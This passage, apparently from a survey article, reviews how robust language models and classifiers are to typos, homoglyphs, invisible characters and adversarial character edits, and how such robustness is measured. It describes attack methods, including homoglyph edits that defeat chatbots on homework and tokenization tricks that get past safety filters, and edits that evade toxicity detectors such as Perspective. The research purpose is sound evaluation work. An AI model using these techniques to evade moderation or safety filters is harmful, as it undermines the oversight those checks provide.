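Training models to follow instructions raised their scores on both clean and damaged text, but the gap between the two stayed about the same and sometimes grew. Jain and colleagues found a similar pattern with retokenization, where both scores rose but a gap remained. Adding more worked examples to the prompt didn't close the gap in the typo experiment either. Those examples showed how to do the task, while the example that helped in the invisible-character experiment showed how to repair the text.

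The next table shows the percentage of its clean score that each model family lost when 10% of words contained an error. Negative numbers are gains.

| Language | Gemma 3 | Qwen3 | OLMo 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | −2.0 | 5.6 | 3.0 |
| German | 1.5 | 4.0 | 6.4 |
| French | 2.8 | 3.3 | 6.3 |
| Greek | −0.2 | 6.5 | 5.1 |
| Arabic | 9.7 | 5.5 | 6.9 |
| Hindi | 9.4 | 10.0 | 8.6 |
| Russian | 11.9 | 4.7 | 15.8 |
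| Bengali | 10.6 | 17.5 | 5.9 |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that models are most robust in English and in other Latin-alphabet languages with plenty of training data. The Gemma results fit this fairly well, apart from Greek. But in the Qwen family, German, French, Russian and Arabic all lost less than English. OLMo lost little in Bengali, possibly because its clean score there was only 20.3, compared with 57.5 in English. The mix of tasks also differed between languages, so the ranking is rough. Errors in the source text harmed the Gemma models' translations into English more than their translations from English, which again suggests that the models are weaker at reading the other languages.

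Language models can fail on corrupted prompts because they answer in the wrong format, even when they can still read the question. In *Token Constraint Decoding Improves Robustness on Question Answering for Large Language Models*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2025) added stray spaces to multiple-choice prompts, for instance after the word "Answer:". Gemma 3 1B's accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a test with five options per question, fell from 42.99% to 0%. Random guessing would score about 20%, so the model was probably giving answers in a form that the scoring program rejected. Limiting its output to the permitted answers and listing them in the prompt brought accuracy back to more than 40%, which indicates that the spaces had mainly disrupted the format of its replies.

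### Models stored in fewer bits

Many people run quantized language models, which store each parameter in fewer bits, often 4 instead of 16, to save memory. Ayadi, Daróczi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability Scaling Laws for Quantized Large Language Models*, tested whether quantization makes models more sensitive to corrupted questions. They used six methods to compress four Llama 3 models, with between 1 and 70 billion parameters, to between 2 and 8 bits per parameter. They then asked the models general-knowledge questions from the TriviaQA dataset.

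The researchers altered the questions in 15 ways. Nine changed characters, for example by misspelling "France" as "Frence", doubling a letter, or replacing a letter with a digit. The other six changed words, for example by adding slang or translating "France" into Chinese. None of the changes came from a search for errors that would fool the model.

Compressing the 8-billion-parameter model to 4 bits (quantization) hardly changed its accuracy on damaged questions. With three of the five methods tested at this size, compression made high uncertainty estimates a better sign of a wrong answer. Ayadi and colleagues write that quantization "enhances the robustness" of language models, but this is true only of the uncertainty estimates, since compressing a given model does not make its answers more accurate.

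For a fixed amount of memory, 4-bit models answered damaged questions most accurately, because compression lets a larger model fit in the same space. Qwen3-32B at 4 bits, for example, takes up about 15.3 gigabytes, the same as Qwen3-8B at 16 bits. At 2 bits, the compressed models behaved very differently from the originals, and even more parameters couldn't make up for it. These trends combine all 15 kinds of damage, so they don't show how much of the effect comes from typos. Larger models answered more damaged questions correctly, but their uncertainty estimates on those questions were less reliable.

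### Look-alike digits in homework questions

Models recover corrupted text from context best when they can already predict the original wording, and an attacker can exploit this. *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* describes an attempt to make discrete mathematics homework questions unsolvable for chatbots. Replacing letters with homoglyphs was mostly not enough. ChatGPT and Gemini answered one question correctly after the researchers had disguised nearly every character, which made it difficult even for people to read.

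The researchers took a standard textbook exercise, proving that a nonzero rational number times an irrational number is irrational, and deleted the first "rational". The models restored the word without comment. They seem to have identified the exercise and answered its standard version.

The researchers therefore changed a detail of each question and wrote the new detail with a look-alike character that the model couldn't identify. A well-known puzzle asks how to measure 4 gallons with jugs that hold 8, 5 and 3 gallons. The researchers replaced the "8" with a character that looks like "6". Gemini solved the original puzzle instead of the new one that a person would solve. In another question, ChatGPT ignored a look-alike "7" in front of x and proved the theorem without it.

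Replacing more characters sometimes helped the model. When the researchers replaced every numerator in the sum 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … with a look-alike "7", the repetition made the symbol look like a deliberate constant. ChatGPT read it as π, moved it outside the sum and did the rest of the algebra correctly. When they replaced only the first "1", ChatGPT treated it as a display error and solved the familiar sum.

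The paper reports that the attack succeeded on all 69 questions without images. It took an average of 1.54 attempts per question on ChatGPT and 1.67 on Gemini, with about three altered characters per attempt. These numbers don't measure the effect of homoglyphs alone. The researchers could revise a question after each failed attempt, up to five times for ChatGPT and twelve for Gemini, so they were searching for a weakness using only the models' final answers. They also don't report testing the revised questions with ordinary digits, which would show how many the models could solve without homoglyphs. The smallest number of altered characters was zero, so at least one model failed on a question that contained no homoglyph.

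The paper is from May 2026 but doesn't name the versions of ChatGPT and Gemini. They are probably newer than the other models in these experiments, which all came out in 2025 or earlier. If so, current models still have this weakness, but they may handle invisible characters and typing errors better than the results suggest.

### Random errors and chosen edits

Chan and colleagues compared random token replacements with optimized ones. They picked random positions in a text and used gradients to find 50 promising replacement tokens for each. They then tested these and kept the one that raised the model's loss most. As a control, they put random tokens at the same positions. The optimized tokens disturbed the output more in all six models. An attacker who also chose the positions could presumably do more harm.

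This experiment replaced tokens, not characters, and used small, old models. Gan and colleagues provide more relevant evidence. The typos they chose using Mistral-7B did far more harm to Vicuna-33B than the same number of random typos. Neither result gives a way to calculate the damage from chosen edits using only the damage from random ones. DeepSeek-Reasoner scored 88.5% with an invisible character after every letter, but this isn't a robust accuracy, because nobody searched for the characters that would do the most harm.

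An attacker may not have to change the text. Jain and colleagues cite 2025 work by Renato Geh and others, which found that unusual tokenizations of a request can get past a model's safety filters while the model still understands it. The attacker must be able to send tokens directly to the model, because a chatbot that accepts only text uses its own tokenizer to split every request in the standard way.

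### Models that read bytes

Some models read bytes, the units in which computers store text, instead of word pieces from a fixed vocabulary. Jain and colleagues name ByT5, MegaByte, MambaByte and the Byte Latent Transformer as examples but don't test them. In UTF-8, the usual encoding, an English letter takes one byte. Replacing the "c" in "charming" with a percent sign changes one byte and leaves the other seven unchanged, whereas the same edit may make a tokenizer split the whole word into different pieces. An inserted "A" also stays separate from the letter beside it, at least in the input.

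Experiments with single-character tokens suggest that reading bytes would prevent some of these failures but not others. Forcing Qwen3-30B to keep every character separate removed the extra damage from the letter "A", so a byte-level model should avoid that failure. But with invisible characters, the letters already had separate tokens, and the model still lost about half of its accuracy. Reading bytes wouldn't remove this noise and might increase it, since most of the 256 variation selectors take four bytes each. One selector after every English letter would add almost four times as many bytes of noise as there are of text. This comparison is rough, because a model trained on bytes from the start could learn to ignore such sequences better than Qwen3 does.

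Homoglyphs remain a problem too. The Latin "a" is one byte, while the Cyrillic "а" is two, neither of which matches it. The bytes don't show that the letters look alike, so the model has to learn this from examples or infer the letter from the rest of the word.

Small networks that read characters were only moderately more robust to an attacker's edits than those that read words. DeepWordBug did less damage to a character-level network than to a word-level one, but in the exhaustive test of character-level classifiers, a single edit could still change the classification of many reviews. These networks are much smaller than a modern byte-level language model and were trained on far less text.

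## How robustness is measured

The attack success rate normally leaves out the texts that the model got wrong before the attack, while robust accuracy counts them as mistakes. If the model made any such mistakes, an attack success rate of 64% therefore means that it still classifies less than 36% of all texts correctly.

### From success rate to robust accuracy

Suppose a test has N texts, the model classifies C of them correctly, and the attack then fools it on A of those C. Clean accuracy is C/N and the ASR is A/C. The model still gets C − A texts right, so

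robust accuracy = (C − A)/N = (C/N) × (1 − A/C) = clean accuracy × (1 − ASR)

TextAttack's *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?*, part of the documentation for a software library that runs attacks, gives an example with 200 texts. The model classified 157 correctly (78.5%), and the attack fooled it on 128 of those, an attack success rate (ASR) of 81.5%. The model still classified the other 29 correctly, which is 14.5% of the 200 and matches the result of the formula.

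The formula works only if the denominator of the ASR is C. OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* defines the ASR as the percentage of attacks that cause a wrong output, which doesn't specify whether texts the model already misclassified count. If they did, the ASR of one-edit attacks on the standard BERT classifier would be 66.7% instead of 64.0%. The "adversarial accuracy" in Holistic AI's software documentation is easily confused with robust accuracy, but its denominator is C, so it equals 1 − ASR and is usually higher.

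The next table applies the formula to the adversarial-training experiment on SST-2. All figures are percentages.

| Training | Clean accuracy | ASR, Charmer (one edit) | Robust accuracy, Charmer | Robust accuracy, TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.43 | 64.02 | 33 | 4 |
| With Charmer | 87.20 | 20.34 | 69 | 4 |
| With TextGrad | 80.94 | 67.34 | 26 | 23 |

Converting ASR to robust accuracy makes training with TextGrad look worse against typos. The training raised ASR only slightly but lowered robust accuracy by about seven percentage points, about four of which come from the loss of clean accuracy alone. These figures are approximate because they were calculated by multiplying averages over five runs.

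A defence can also lower the ASR without making the model more robust. If it makes the model misclassify, before any attack, the texts that attacks used to break, those texts are excluded from the calculation. The ASR then falls even though the model classifies no more texts correctly under attack than it did without the defence.

Robust encodings, which give a word and its likely misspellings the same code, had a related problem on RTE. When Abad Rocamora and colleagues let Charmer make any edit, it caused the model with robust encodings to misclassify 65.93% of the texts it attacked, compared with 92.17% for the model with the word-recognition corrector. But the model with robust encodings had classified only 135 of the 277 unaltered texts correctly (48.74%). A program that always gives the same answer would score about 50% on RTE, which has two classes of roughly equal size, and no edit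 could change its answer.

Under attack, the defended model got 46 of the 277 texts right, a robust accuracy of 16.6%. Even under the Pruthi-Jones constraints, which reduced the ASR to 2.96%, its robust accuracy was only 47.3%. Comparing the model with a constant answer reveals the problem, which robust accuracy alone wouldn't have shown because 16.6% is still better than the corrector's 4.7%.

### Why two published figures may not be comparable

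*TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack as four parts: a goal that defines success, constraints on the altered text, a set of possible changes, and a search method. Comparing two attacks shows which search method is better only if the other three parts match, and they often don't. In TextAttack's versions of published attacks, for example, DeepWordBug limits the Levenshtein distance from the original text, TextBugger limits how far the text's Universal Sentence Encoder similarity to the original can fall, and the attack by Pruthi and colleagues sets a minimum word length and a maximum number of changed words.

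Constraints can explain the whole difference in success rate between two attacks. TextFooler succeeded more often than GeneticAttack, but when Morris and colleagues held the constraints equal, they found that the improvement came from TextFooler applying its constraints more leniently. *Don't Search for a Search Method* (2021) found that a method that repeatedly sampled word replacements at random succeeded on only 17.3% of film reviews and 18.7% of sentence pairs under strict constraints. Without the constraints, every method tested approached 100%. A success rate near 100% may therefore be a poor measure of the quality of the search.

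For character-level attacks, the number and kind of permitted edits matter just as much. Charmer's success depended heavily on how many edits it could make and, against the robust encodings, on which characters it could use.

How a model preprocesses text can have an equally large effect on measured robustness. In *Perturbations in the Wild*, Le, Lee and colleagues (2022) tested VIPER, an attack that adds accents to letters, on a set of toxic comments. It fooled RoBERTa every time but BERT only 8% of the time, because their version of BERT removes accents from its input. When they also removed accents from RoBERTa's input, the attack's success rate fell to 9%. The initial gap therefore doesn't show that BERT understands altered words better.

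Two papers may test different attacks under the same name. Le and colleagues describe DeepWordBug as replacing letters with homoglyphs, and converting these back to ordinary letters cut its success rate against BERT on the toxic comments from 56% to 4%. In the comparison with Charmer, DeepWordBug made ordinary typos such as "Wcharming", which this conversion would leave unchanged.

Query limits can change a ranking as well. In *A Strong Baseline for Query Efficient Attacks in a Black Box Setting* (2021), two rival word-replacement attacks needed at least 20 and 50 times as many queries as the paper's own method. A ranking by success rate alone counts successes that took more queries than many attackers could make. If a service blocked users after 500 queries, for example, Charmer couldn't finish its first round on an average SST-2 review, but Charmer-Fast could.

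Studies also differ in which part of the input they alter. Charmer edited only the second text in sentence-pair tasks and left the instructions unchanged in prompts for chat models. Zhao and colleagues put typos only in the test questions. PromptRobust, a benchmark formerly called PromptBench, alters the instruction instead. A model may answer a misspelled question correctly but fail when the instruction is misspelled, so results from one kind of test don't predict results from the other.

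Results also differ because studies attack different texts. Abad Rocamora and colleagues used the first 1,000 texts of large datasets, while Le and colleagues drew 200 at random and repeated this three times. With a single sample of 200 attacked texts, chance alone can move a success rate near 50% by about seven percentage points in either direction. Le and colleagues also attacked only harmful comments, trying to make them pass as harmless. Converting their success rates to robust accuracy therefore requires the model's clean accuracy on harmful comments, not on all comments.

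### How invalid examples can reverse a ranking

Most studies count an attack as successful if it changes the model's answer, even if it also changes the correct answer. The following numbers are invented to show how much this can matter. A model classifies 100 texts correctly. Two attacks, A and B, are each applied to all 100 texts, and people then check the results.

| Invented example | Attack A | Attack B |
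|---|---|---|
| Model's answer changed | 90 | 70 |
| Right answer changed as well (invalid) | 40 | 7 |
| Valid adversarial examples | 50 | 63 |
| ASR without a check | 90% | 70% |
| ASR with invalid examples counted as failures | 50% | 63% |
| ASR with invalid examples left out entirely | 83% | 68% |

Attack A has the higher success rate when validity isn't checked, but B does when invalid examples count as failures. If the researchers instead exclude invalid examples from both the numerator and the denominator, A succeeds on 50 of 60 texts (83%) and B on 63 of 93 (68%), so A ranks higher again. Readers therefore can't interpret a paper's ranking if it says only that it "removed invalid examples".

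Counting invalid examples as failures is the better way to measure how often an attack produces valid adversarial examples. It may still overestimate the model's robustness, because an attack that stopped at the first changed answer might have found a valid example if it had continued. Rejecting invalid texts during the search would avoid this problem, but the search would have to rely on imperfect automatic proxies for meaning.

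### Searching for the worst case

A search for adversarial examples tests how a model performs when someone is trying to break it. Each valid example proves that the model fails on that text, but a failed attack doesn't prove that the model is robust there. The robust accuracy measured by an attack is therefore an upper bound on the true figure. Invalid examples weaken this conclusion because they count as failures even though the model was right to change its answer.

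Charmer's results on QNLI show directly that the search can miss edits that would have worked. Removing a rule that restricts edits only adds options, so a perfect search would never do worse with fewer rules. Yet Charmer's success rate against the word-recognition corrector fell from 43.05% to 42.51% when the researchers allowed repeated edits to the same word. Against the robust encodings, it fell from 1.05% to 0.79% when they allowed edits to short words. The extra options must have led the greedy search away from some successful edits.

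Running several attacks gives a tighter bound, provided that a text counts as robust only if the model withstands them all. The SecML-Torch library includes a worst-case success rate for this purpose in its *secmlt.metrics package*. Testing with only one attack can make a model look much more robust than it is. *TextAttack* reports that a small network trained on 3,000 SST-2 reviews had a clean accuracy of 77.30%, which fell to 59.01% under the attack by Pruthi and colleagues, 23.46% under DeepWordBug and 2.23% under TextFooler.

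### Measuring average damage

Random-noise tests measure how much accuracy a model loses when no attacker chooses the errors. The researcher sets a noise rate or intensity, alters the texts once or several times, and measures accuracy again. This takes few queries, and the uncertainty from sampling is easy to calculate. However, the result applies only to the kind of noise tested; MulTypo showed a large difference between random errors and realistic typing errors.

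An average is a poor measure of what an attacker can achieve. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 2% of random typos in a text change the model's answer. A user who makes one typo will rarely notice a problem, but an attacker who tries 100 independent typos has an 87% chance of finding at least one that works. Repeated sampling is effectively a simple search, which is why the random method in *Don't Search for a Search Method* succeeded so often once it had enough freedom.

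### Collecting edits from real writers

A third approach takes altered words from human-written text. Le and colleagues collected more than 600,000 of them from over 18 million texts, including social media posts, news comments and search queries. People online often alter words on purpose, for emphasis or to avoid moderation, and follow no fixed rule. They repeat letters ("dirrrty"), add hyphens ("de-pres-sion"), use look-alikes ("mor0ns") or capitalize part of a word to mock someone ("democRATs").

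The researchers' method, ANTHRO, finds such variants by their sound. It converts each word to a code that keeps the first letters, drops later vowels and replaces the remaining consonants with digits. "Democrats" and "demokRATs" both get the code DE5263. ANTHRO also recognizes look-alike characters, such as a zero for "o". To attack a text, it looks for collected words that have the same code as a word in the text and are within a chosen Levenshtein distance of it. It replaces the most important words first, using the variant that most lowers the probability of the right answer.

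Le and colleagues tested how realistic earlier attacks were by having each one alter offensive words and checking whether people had used the altered versions. For Reddit, they counted variants of five words that at least 50 commenters had used. They also searched 34 million comments on news sites for variants of more than 3,000 words.

| Attack | Variants found on Reddit | Variants found in news comments |
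|---|---|---|
| TextBugger | 51.6% | 7.10% |
| VIPER | 3.2% | 0.13% |
| DeepWordBug | 0% | 0.27% |
| ANTHRO | 82.4% | 55.7% |

ANTHRO had an advantage in this test because its collection came partly from Reddit and news comments. The low figures for the other attacks are more informative, because they suggest that a model can fail on many artificial edits that almost never appear in ordinary comments, though an attacker can still use them.

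The collected edits were harder to undo. Le and colleagues placed three correction steps before the classifiers: one for accents, one for homoglyphs and the neural spelling corrector NeuSpell. Averaged over three datasets and two models, ANTHRO still succeeded 73.7% of the time and TextBugger 66.3%. The higher figures in the paper's abstract, about 83% for BERT and 91% for RoBERTa, are for a combined attack that could also use TextBugger's edits. ANTHRO alone averaged 63% on BERT and 84% on RoBERTa with the same corrections.

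When people compared altered texts from ANTHRO and TextBugger, they more often chose ANTHRO's as closer to the original meaning and more likely to have been written by a person. This comparison shows which attack did better, but not how many of ANTHRO's texts still had the same correct answer as the originals. ANTHRO's sentences are also only partly natural, because each altered word comes from text a person wrote, but the attack determines where it appears.

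A collection can't cover edits nobody has made yet, so a defence may pass this test and still be weak. Le and colleagues trained a classifier that receives only the sound codes of words. ANTHRO fooled it on 2% to 15% of texts, depending on the dataset. An attack combining ANTHRO with TextBugger fooled it on 86% of the toxic comments and 92% of the cyberbullying texts, because TextBugger's typos often change how a word sounds.

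In the same paper's test of Perspective, Google's detector of toxic comments, deliberately chosen edits lowered the score far more than random ones. On 200 toxic texts, the service scored 0.95 before any changes, 0.90 with random human-written variants in 25% of each text, and 0.82 with variants in 50%. Under the combined attack, it scored 0.12. Le and colleagues call this score precision, which normally means the share of flagged texts that are toxic. On a set of only toxic texts, that would always be 1, so the score is probably the share that Perspective flagged.

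### How benchmarks calculate their scores

TextAttack reports clean accuracy, ASR and robust accuracy (which it calls "accuracy under attack"), along with the average number of queries and the share of words changed. The user selects the goal that defines a successful attack, so success rates for different goals measure different kinds of failure. For a classifier, the goal is normally any wrong class or one particular wrong class. For a translation system, it can be an output that shares no words with the original translation, or one whose BLEU score falls below a limit.

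Some benchmarks publish a fixed set of altered texts or a fixed list of changes, such as Eger and Benz's catalogue of nine kinds of attack. Testing models on the same texts makes their scores easier to compare. But a fixed set contains no edits chosen to exploit a newer model's weaknesses, so a high score for that model may only mean that old attacks transfer poorly to it.

Recent benchmarks for large language models often report the relative performance drop:

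relative drop = (clean score − score on altered text) / clean score

PromptRobust calls this relative drop the performance drop rate. For a classifier under attack, it equals the ASR if texts that the model misclassified before the attack still count as wrong afterwards. With random noise the two can differ, because some edits turn a wrong answer into a right one. These gains offset some of the right answers that the model lost, so the relative drop understates the losses and can be negative.

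A relative drop also depends heavily on the starting score. In the MulTypo experiment, the smallest and largest Gemma models both lost just over two points when 10% of words contained errors. The relative drop was much larger for the smallest model because its average score was about 21, compared with about 59 for the largest.

Guessing distorts the measure further. If a model's accuracy on a balanced two-class task falls from 60% to 55%, its relative drop is only 8%, but it has lost half of its advantage over the 50% it would score by always giving the same answer. Reporting this baseline beside the scores lets readers see the difference.

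In a 2026 study of compressed models, Ayadi and colleagues measured accuracy under 15 kinds of random damage to the questions, and how well the models' uncertainty identified wrong answers. They measured uncertainty as the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, H = −Σ p log p, averaged over the answer. Entropy is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens. They then calculated AUCROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. A model can therefore make more mistakes on damaged questions than on undamaged ones and still have a higher AUCROC, if entropy better separates its wrong answers from its right ones.

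### What a result needs to report

Readers can interpret a robustness result, and compare it with another, if the paper gives the following details:

- the clean accuracy, the ASR with its denominator, the robust accuracy, and the score of a constant or random answer
- the exact version of the model, including any correction or normalization of its input
- the attack and its settings, whether it saw the model's scores, and whether it searched against the defence as well as the model
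- the maximum number of edits, the permitted characters, and any words or positions that the attack had to leave alone
- the query limit and the average number of queries, with failed attacks included
- which parts of the input could change, such as the question, the instruction or only one of two sentences
- which texts the researchers used, how many there were, and how much the results varied between samples or training runs
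- for random noise, the error rate and how the program chose the errors
- how many successful examples people checked, how many kept the right answer, and how the calculation treated the rest
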